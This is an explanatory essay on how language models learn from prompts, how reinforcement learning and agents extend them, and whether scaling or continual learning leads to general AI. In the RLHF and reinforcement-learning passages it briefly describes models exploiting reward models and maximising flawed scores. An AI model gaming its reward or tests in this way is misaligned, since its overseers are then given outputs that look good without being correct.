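Radford and colleagues' main model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights and, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. A filter had removed most non-English pages, leaving about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU when translating from French, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Translating into French, it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. To get a summary of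 an article, the researchers added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces summaries, to the end of the text. The results scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. But the score fell by 6.4 points without the abbreviation, which suggests that a few characters were enough to specify the task.

GPT-2 did better at answering questions about a document. On CoQA, a test made of conversations about a text, it reached an F1 of 55 and matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the 127,000 examples they had trained on. However, it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document, the same kind of weakness that Jia and Liang's added sentences had exploited. When it had to answer from memory, it got 4.1 per cent right on Natural Questions, a collection of search-engine questions, while systems with a retriever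 got between 30 and 50 per cent. But the smallest of the four models in the experiment had not managed more than 1 per cent, and OpenAI next built a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

### GPT-3 against the specialists

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented this model, GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested it with three kinds of prompt (the text that the user gives the model). Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction or question, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts added as many as would fit into the context window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. The weights stayed the same in all these tests, whereas the specialised systems in the table had all been fine-tuned, usually on thousands of labelled examples or more.

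| Test | Best specialised system | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 45.5 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 90.7 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (spans, some questions unanswerable) | 93.0 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
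| DROP (arithmetic and counting on a passage) | 89.1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 78.5 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive because the specialised system could search 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 had to answer from its weights. GPT-3 was far behind on tests that required close reading or calculation, and it trailed UnifiedQA by 27 points on ARC. In 2020, a developer with enough labelled examples still got better results by training a specialised model. GPT-3's advantage was that someone without labelled examples could have a usable system within minutes.

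The last three columns also show how much the examples in the prompt helped. On WebQuestions the score almost tripled. GPT-3 cannot have learned the missing facts from a few dozen unrelated questions and answers, so it must have already learned many of them in training. Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent with examples, which showed that the answer must be exactly one word. In these cases the examples probably helped the model identify the task but did little to teach it how to do the task. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model could also learn something new from its prompt.

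### Learning a new function from the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, designed an experiment in which the model could not simply recognise a familiar task. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind T5 and the GPT models, from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each prompt was based on a hidden linear function, which multiplies each input number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The prompt listed inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output the network had to predict.

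A case with two coefficients shows what this involves. The prompt contains two examples, (1, 1) → 1 and (1, −1) → 3, followed by the new input (3, 2). In the first example, the coefficients add up to 1. In the second, the first coefficient is 3 more than the second, so they must be 2 and −1. The answer is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. With only the first example, many pairs of coefficients would fit. The standard choice is the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (0.5, 0.5), which gives 2.5.

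Garg and colleagues used 20 coefficients, drawn at random for each prompt. Training minimised the average squared error over every position in the prompt:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\left(M_\theta(P^i) - f(x_{i+1})\right)^2\right]$$

Here *M* is the network with weights θ, *f* is the hidden function, and *P*ⁱ is a prompt with *i* solved examples and one new input. The researchers trained the network on 32 million random functions, then froze the weights and tested it on new functions. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the optimal method for this problem, reaches zero error at 20 examples.

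Memorization cannot explain this result. Even the closest match among the 32 million functions seen in training would have left an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well as the original, although its closest match would have left an error of 0.5. The weights must therefore contain a general method for working out coefficients. In the definition *a* = *f*(*p*, *q*), the mapping *f* is still fixed, but part of what it does is learn from *p*.

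The method had limits. When the researchers made the test inputs three times as large as in training, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, although the arithmetic of the problem is the same at any scale. The network could learn new linear functions because it had trained on millions of them. To learn decision trees from a prompt, it needed separate training on decision trees. It then beat standard tree-learning programs, with an error of 0.12 after 100 examples against 0.31 for the best of them. The experiment shows that a transformer with fixed weights can learn a function that was not in its training data. Garg and colleagues left open how far language models do this with the tasks that people give them.

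### How the mechanism works

Transformers move information between tokens by attention. Each layer contains several units called attention heads. For every token *i*, a head calculates three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head's output at token *t* is

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}\; v_i$$

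The fraction is a softmax, as in the span reader. An earlier token whose key matches the current query well gets a large share of the weight, and the head mostly copies its value.

Two attention heads working together can continue a pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the example A B C A B, where the natural next token is C. A head in an early layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so the position of C also records "preceded by B". At the second B, a later head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of C. This works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training.

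Induction heads matter in language models too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers switched off these heads in models learning artificial sequences from their context, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion lost most of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) recounts that induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, at the same time as learning from context improves sharply. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed for a simplified transformer that the time until the heads appear grows with the square of the context length.

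Models can also sort sentences they have never seen, which copying what followed an identical token can't explain. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three models of 3 to 4 billion weights prompts in which made-up labels followed ordinary sentences, such as "foo" after each pleasant remark and "bar" after each complaint. The models labelled the next sentence correctly. Gao and Gao found that about twenty heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the label after it. The type serves as a key, and the label's own identity is the value. About ninety heads in later layers then match the new sentence's type to these keys and copy the corresponding labels. About two dozen other heads counteract the model's tendency to favour the most recent label.

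They tested this by changing a prompt and transferring parts of the model's internal calculation into a run on the original prompt. When they swapped the two labels throughout, transferring the values alone reproduced 86 per cent of the effect in one model. When they replaced a sentence with one of the opposite type, transferring the keys reproduced about four fifths. Replacing a sentence with another of the same type hardly changed the answer. This is strong causal evidence, but only for sorting sentences into two classes.

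A different account treats learning in context as training in miniature, by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. For a linear function whose coefficients all start at zero, one step gives a prediction of

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

where η is the size of the step. This has the same form as attention without the softmax: the example inputs are the keys, their outputs are the values, and the new input is the query. In the two-coefficient case above, the dot products of (3, 2) with the two example inputs are 5 and 1. With a step of one half, the prediction is ½ × (1 × 5 + 3 × 1) = 4, the correct answer.

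One step succeeds here because the two example inputs are at right angles and equally long. With random inputs it does much worse, and Garg and colleagues' network easily beat an estimate of this form. More layers could carry out more steps. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes research that builds such weights by hand. This proves that a transformer can contain the procedure, but not that training produces it. The review also covers a Bayesian account, in which the model combines the examples with expectations from training to make the best possible prediction. This account describes what the network computes, and could be true whether the network matches keys or does something like gradient descent.

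### Where learning from context falls short

Models with far fewer than hundreds of billions of weights can learn in context. Gao and Gao found the same parts in a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Garg and colleagues' network learned in context with fewer than 10 million, though it was trained only for that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places the emergence of in-context learning beyond hundreds of billions of weights, which fits GPT-3's history but is no longer right as a general rule.

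More examples do not always help. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow exact rules. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights could accept 128,000 tokens, but they stopped improving well before that limit, and their predictions later got worse as more examples were added. These models are small by current standards, so larger ones may not stop improving at the same point. Still, the result shows that a model does not necessarily learn from all the examples that fit in its context window.

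A model may also pick up a rule without being able to use it freely. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models could internally represent new meanings from their context but still fail to apply them flexibly. Models that wrote out their reasoning did somewhat better.

Models can also make the opposite mistake of following the context too readily. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether models can tell when a rule in the prompt should not govern the answer, and found both commercial and open models unreliable. Some training methods meant to improve in-context learning made the problem worse, reducing accuracy on questions about the real world by up to 15 per cent. Training that included checks on the context improved accuracy by about 9 per cent on average. In the wholesaler's case, the model might apply last year's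 surcharge from an old e-mail as if it were the current rule.

### From answering to acting

GPT-3 continued text, and a continuation is not always an answer. After a single question it might write more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers corrected this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022. They first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

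$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B, for instance, mean a 73 per cent chance that people prefer A. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

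This made models much better at following instructions. But the score predicts what people think of an answer before anyone has acted on it. If the raters don't know the haulier's terms, a confident wrong answer about the surcharge may score as well as a correct one.

Reasoning training uses a different reward. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step becomes part of the context for the next, so a hard problem can get more computation than an easy one. In mathematics and programming, the reward is verifiable because a program can check the result. In a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375. Training then strengthens the steps of each successful attempt in proportion to 0.625 (1 − 0.375) and weakens those of each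 failure in proportion to 0.375. The model can discover methods that no person demonstrated, but only for problems that it sometimes solves and that a program can check.

Tool use lets the model affect something outside the conversation. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a search query or a line of code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this cycle in pursuit of a goal is an agent. If *c* is the context at step *t*, *a* the model's output and *o* the result that comes back, the cycle is

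$$a_t = f_\theta(c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

With access to the firm's files and e-mail, such an agent can look up the purchase order for a strange invoice, compare earlier payments and e-mail the haulier about the surcharge. Developers can also train the whole cycle by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the task succeeds.

The weights θ have no subscript *t* because nothing in the cycle changes them. Human feedback, reasoning training and practice with tools all adjust the weights before release. After release, only the context grows. If the haulier answers the agent's question on Monday, the agent will have to ask again in Tuesday's session unless the software has saved the reply.

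## The case that scaling is enough, and what it requires

Scaling an AI model means training it with more computing power, more data and usually more weights, while keeping the basic method the same. People who think this is enough for AGI usually define AGI as a system that can do most human tasks. They don't regard fixed weights as a serious obstacle, because they expect a model trained broadly enough before release to handle a new job, much as GPT-3 handled tasks that OpenAI had never specifically trained it to do.

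### Hand-built knowledge and computing power

The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power had always proved more effective in the end, by a large margin. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers whose projects last a few years tend to treat the available amount as fixed, so they try to get ahead by building in human knowledge of the subject. This helps only for a while, and a simpler method with far more computation then overtakes it.

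The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, adding learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Question answering fits the pattern too. BASEBALL's programmers wrote its dictionary by hand, while GPT-3 learned its vocabulary and grammar from text.

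Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He concludes that developers should build systems that can discover things and leave out what people have already discovered. It's debatable whether language models meet that condition, since they learn at an enormous scale but mostly from what people have written. Sutton rejects them as the route to general intelligence.

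### Why better prediction might bring intelligence

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the argument specific to neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3 appeared. He argued that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can keep training larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself because it is the easiest way to do well on such varied material. For instance, nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt, but it acquired the ability because this helps to predict text.

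Branwen's argument depends on what a language model learns last. It first learns spelling, common words and grammar, which account for most of the loss. The remaining errors are in passages that require more understanding. Suppose a story says that Ann moved a key from the drawer to the shelf while Ben was out. To predict where Ben will look for it, a model has to keep track of what each character knows. Such passages are rare, so getting them right hardly changes the average loss. Branwen therefore expected the smallest remaining gains in prediction to be the most valuable.

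Results over the next few years favoured his view. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Guessing scores 25 per cent. But OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size and had changed more than the size, so these scores don't isolate the effect of scale.

### What ten times the compute should buy

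For loss, if not for test scores, researchers can calculate the contribution of scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the average loss per token, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and finite data.

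Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind later used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens of training text.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's graphs and found that the formula fitted it poorly. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

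| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the compute | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| Gain | 0.072 | 0.053 |

The last three rows follow from the formula. Ten times the compute allows both the number of weights and the amount of text to grow about 3.16 times (the square root of ten). With the corrected constants, this growth lowers the network term from 0.081 to 0.055 and the data term from 0.075 to 0.049. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected constants give an optimal size of 73 billion weights, close to what DeepMind built, whereas the published constants give about half Chinchilla's size.

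A gain of 0.053 raises the typical probability the model gives to the actual next token (the geometric mean) from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss still above *E*, so the gains shrink while the cost multiplies. Branwen would reply that these gains matter most. The formula can't settle this, because it predicts loss and not which skills will appear.

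### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dates his version of the argument to a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it to Patel in February 2026 in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that clever techniques for particular abilities matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors that keep the calculation numerically stable, normalisation and conditioning.

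The objective is what training pushes the model towards. Predicting the next word is an objective that scales, and so is reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. So in Amodei's view, the reasoning and agent training of recent years continues scaling. Patel objected that pretraining had publicly known scaling laws, while reinforcement learning has none. Amodei answered that other companies have published mathematics contest scores that rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on many kinds of tasks.

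In a relationship of this kind, if ten times as much training raises a score from 40 to 55 per cent, another tenfold increase will raise it to 70. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100, and, as with Chinchilla, each equal gain takes ten times as much training as the one before. The published curves Amodei mentioned are for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. He supported the broader claim only with his description of Anthropic's results.

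### Breadth of data, and the gap with people

Amodei relies heavily on the change he saw at OpenAI between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, about a billion words as he remembers it, and getting better at that collection did little for its predictions of other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, which covered almost everything, and it began to generalise. He recalled that when he gave a model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it completed the pattern, in effect doing linear regression, though not very well.

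Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as training on text did, once the tasks are varied enough. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. Patel asked why companies would build practice environments for particular office programs if models were about to become general learners. Amodei replied that the aim is to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 is a good precedent because GPT-2 was trained on a broader range of text, but it also had more than ten times as many weights, so breadth wasn't the only change.

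A harder objection is that people learn from far less data than models, which train on trillions of words. Amodei admits that this is a real puzzle, but he thinks it is a mistake to compare pretraining with a childhood. A network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, with its regions connected to particular senses. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning over a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

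This explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte of information. That is enough space for evolution to have handed down wiring, drives and a good way of learning, but not many facts. Sutskever gave an example in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his interview with Patel. A man whose brain damage had removed his emotions could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions may act as an inherited sense of how well things are going, and Sutskever wasn't sure whether a model would acquire an equivalent from text.

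Amodei falls back on the argument that the puzzle may not matter, which is a fair reply for anyone who defines AGI by performance. But the gap counts against the model under Chollet's definition, however well the model performs.

### Mathematics and research in 2026

The best evidence for scaling is now what the models have done. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* (2026). The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

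OpenAI links such results directly to pretraining. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a test set of code and GPT-4 about 0.91. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent. These gains look modest, but the change in ability was enormous, roughly as Branwen had predicted.

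These results rule out the idea that models can only repeat what is in their training text, because no text contained the proof. They are weaker evidence about general learning. A program can check mathematical work, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Everything a mathematician needs to know about the Riemann hypothesis is also in print, unlike the wholesaler's arrangement with the haulier.

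AI research itself is a messier test. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Amodei warned Patel against reading too much into such counts, since a model can write nearly all the code without making engineers proportionately more productive. The research organisation METR therefore looked at the pace of progress, with access to Anthropic's internal information. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

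Outsiders can't easily check that reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. How much of the speed-up comes from AI is also disputed, for a reason that bears on what "scaling" means.

### More than one thing has been growing

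A better model can come from a larger training run, more reinforcement learning or better algorithms. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help separate these three sources of improvement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds.

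The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
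| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable in that column. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the AECI scores come from different test configurations.

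From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Those years fit well with Amodei's broader version of the scaling hypothesis, which includes reinforcement learning, but not with a 2023 expectation that all progress would come from bigger pretraining runs.

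Progress in pretraining then sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement fault, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. But some of the acceleration is probably real, because Anthropic's loss on its own test text also fell faster, by 0.034 in the two years to February 2025 and by 0.025 between April and November 2026, if one counts the unreleased model.

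None of this tests the Chinchilla formula, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes the plot had used training compute instead. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company trained larger models or found better ways to train them.

According to Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ by the 6*ND* rule, so these models used at most about 300 times as much, six years later. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has been so rapid that it dominated the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out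 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Someone replying to the post notes that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

At first sight this is awkward for Amodei, whose chief scientist credits most of the progress to the kind of cleverness that the hypothesis plays down. The conflict is smaller if one asks where algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

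$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both gives ten times the progress. METR had attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have wanted for its more productive researchers. Compute matters whichever estimate is right, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

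Some algorithms also give large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describing a design that saves about 10 per cent in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. The larger gain depends on both the algorithm and the compute, so there would be no good way to divide the credit between them.

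A strict version of the scaling hypothesis, that the same training method at a larger scale will reach AGI, doesn't describe how the leading models were made. In a looser version, which has held up much better, prediction followed by reinforcement learning is the right kind of process, and more total compute, some of it used to find improvements, will keep making it better. This version is harder to refute, because almost any new technique could count as an improvement to the process. It would be wrong if progress came to depend on something that prediction and reinforcement learning before release can't supply, and the main candidate is the ability to learn on the job.

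### Sutskever's ages of scaling and research

Sutskever divided the recent past differently when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He said researchers tried out ideas from 2012 to 2020, then scaled from about 2020 to 2025. Companies saw pretraining as a low-risk investment because more compute and data produced a better model. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Text is finite, and he didn't believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything.

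A year later, Sutskever's forecast looks half right. The gains came largely from research, if Kaplan is correct, and no developer has reported making its training run a hundred times larger. But Sutskever was looking for a fundamentally better way to generalise, and the improvements of 2026 seem to have been refinements of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those refinements were enough to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who thought the end of the age of scaling meant that the existing approach was nearly exhausted was mistaken.

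Sutskever himself had noticed that the distinction was getting blurred. He discussed the value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going, which lets training discourage the first wrong step as soon as a line of argument looks hopeless instead of waiting for the final grade. He expects this to save compute but not to make anything newly possible. He asked whether getting more from the same computers in this way is scaling or just a better use of resources.

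### What the route requires

Computing power is the most expensive requirement. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computers and the infrastructure around them in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. A single run of 10²⁶ operations can't account for budgets like these, so much of the money must go on experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and answering customers' requests. Scaling therefore depends on revenue or investment that can keep up with these growing costs.

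Training text is less of an immediate limit than Sutskever's remark suggests. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run a hundred times larger would need 180 trillion, and one about 270 times larger would use the whole stock. Developers who want small, cheap models train them on far more than 20 tokens per weight and will reach the limit sooner. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, the frontier can advance for some time before text runs out, but if it needs much larger runs, developers will have to make up the shortfall with something besides human text.

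Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, each with a task, somewhere to attempt it and a way to score the result. Sutskever said developers didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they used all the text they could get. For reinforcement learning they have to decide which environments to build, and he suspects that they often base them on the tests they want to look good on. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to 机器之心, and even one badly designed reward can do damage, because intensive training teaches the model to maximize the score. An environment for the wholesaler's job would have to simulate suppliers, deliveries and disputes, and would need a way to check which payments were right.

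Models also learn much less per unit of compute from practice than from reading. In pretraining, every token comes with a correct answer. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an attempt of 100,000 tokens ends in a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model passes once in a hundred attempts. Sutskever had heard that companies already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Models use further compute to reason for longer once they are in use. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) reports that some recent models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training.

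Scaling also requires a reward for work that nobody can check automatically, and money can't straightforwardly provide one. Amodei put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, and most of his remaining technical doubt concerned tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He believes that skills learned on checkable tasks already transfer substantially to these. The wholesaler's invoices raise a more ordinary problem, since the right answer depends on facts that exist only inside the firm. Amodei relies on the model learning such facts from a very long context once it has started work.

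## The case for learning throughout use, and what it requires

The wholesaler's arrangement with the haulier is an awkward exception for those who expect scaling to be enough, but the normal case for those who want systems to keep learning after release. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed explained why in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with two investors. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any system in it, if only because it contains other systems. Two machines of equal size could never model each other completely. Every system therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the system is in. Training before release can't supply it, because nobody knows in advance which firm, clients or habits a given copy will meet.

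### The limits of imitation

Silver and Sutton make the case most fully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and was one of the main people behind AlphaGo. He and Sutton accept that imitating people can make a machine competent at a huge range of tasks, but they doubt that imitation can take it much further. Human text can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet, and the text that could still improve a strong model is running out. Human ratings also limit a model, because a rater who doesn't see that an unusual strategy is better than the familiar one will give it a low score, and training will then discourage it.

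Silver and Sutton conclude that further progress needs data that improves as the system improves. The system's own attempts provide such data, because a stronger system can attempt harder tasks. The system will eventually outgrow any fixed program for producing artificial examples.

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can go well beyond its examples when its answers are very easy to check, but weaker evidence about offices and hospitals. Sutton drew this distinction himself in an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025), saying that in mathematics a machine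 works out the consequences of known rules, but in the physical world it has to learn what the consequences are.

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. Later evidence supports their point about discoveries better. Developers trained the models that proved new theorems in 2026 partly by reinforcement learning. This is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, although it took place before release.

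### From short exchanges to a continuing stream

Silver and Sutton want each system to have a single stream of actions and observations that continues for years, as an animal's does, rather than separate sessions. A health assistant connected to someone's watch could follow their sleep and exercise for many months and change its advice when a plan stopped working. It could also accept a short-term loss for the sake of a long-term goal.

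As an example of a distant goal, Patel raised the case of a founder whose only payoff is the sale of her company after ten years. Sutton answered with temporal-difference learning, a method he published in 1988, which trains a value function like the one Sutskever described. The system learns from each change in *V*, the total reward it expects from its present situation *s*:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

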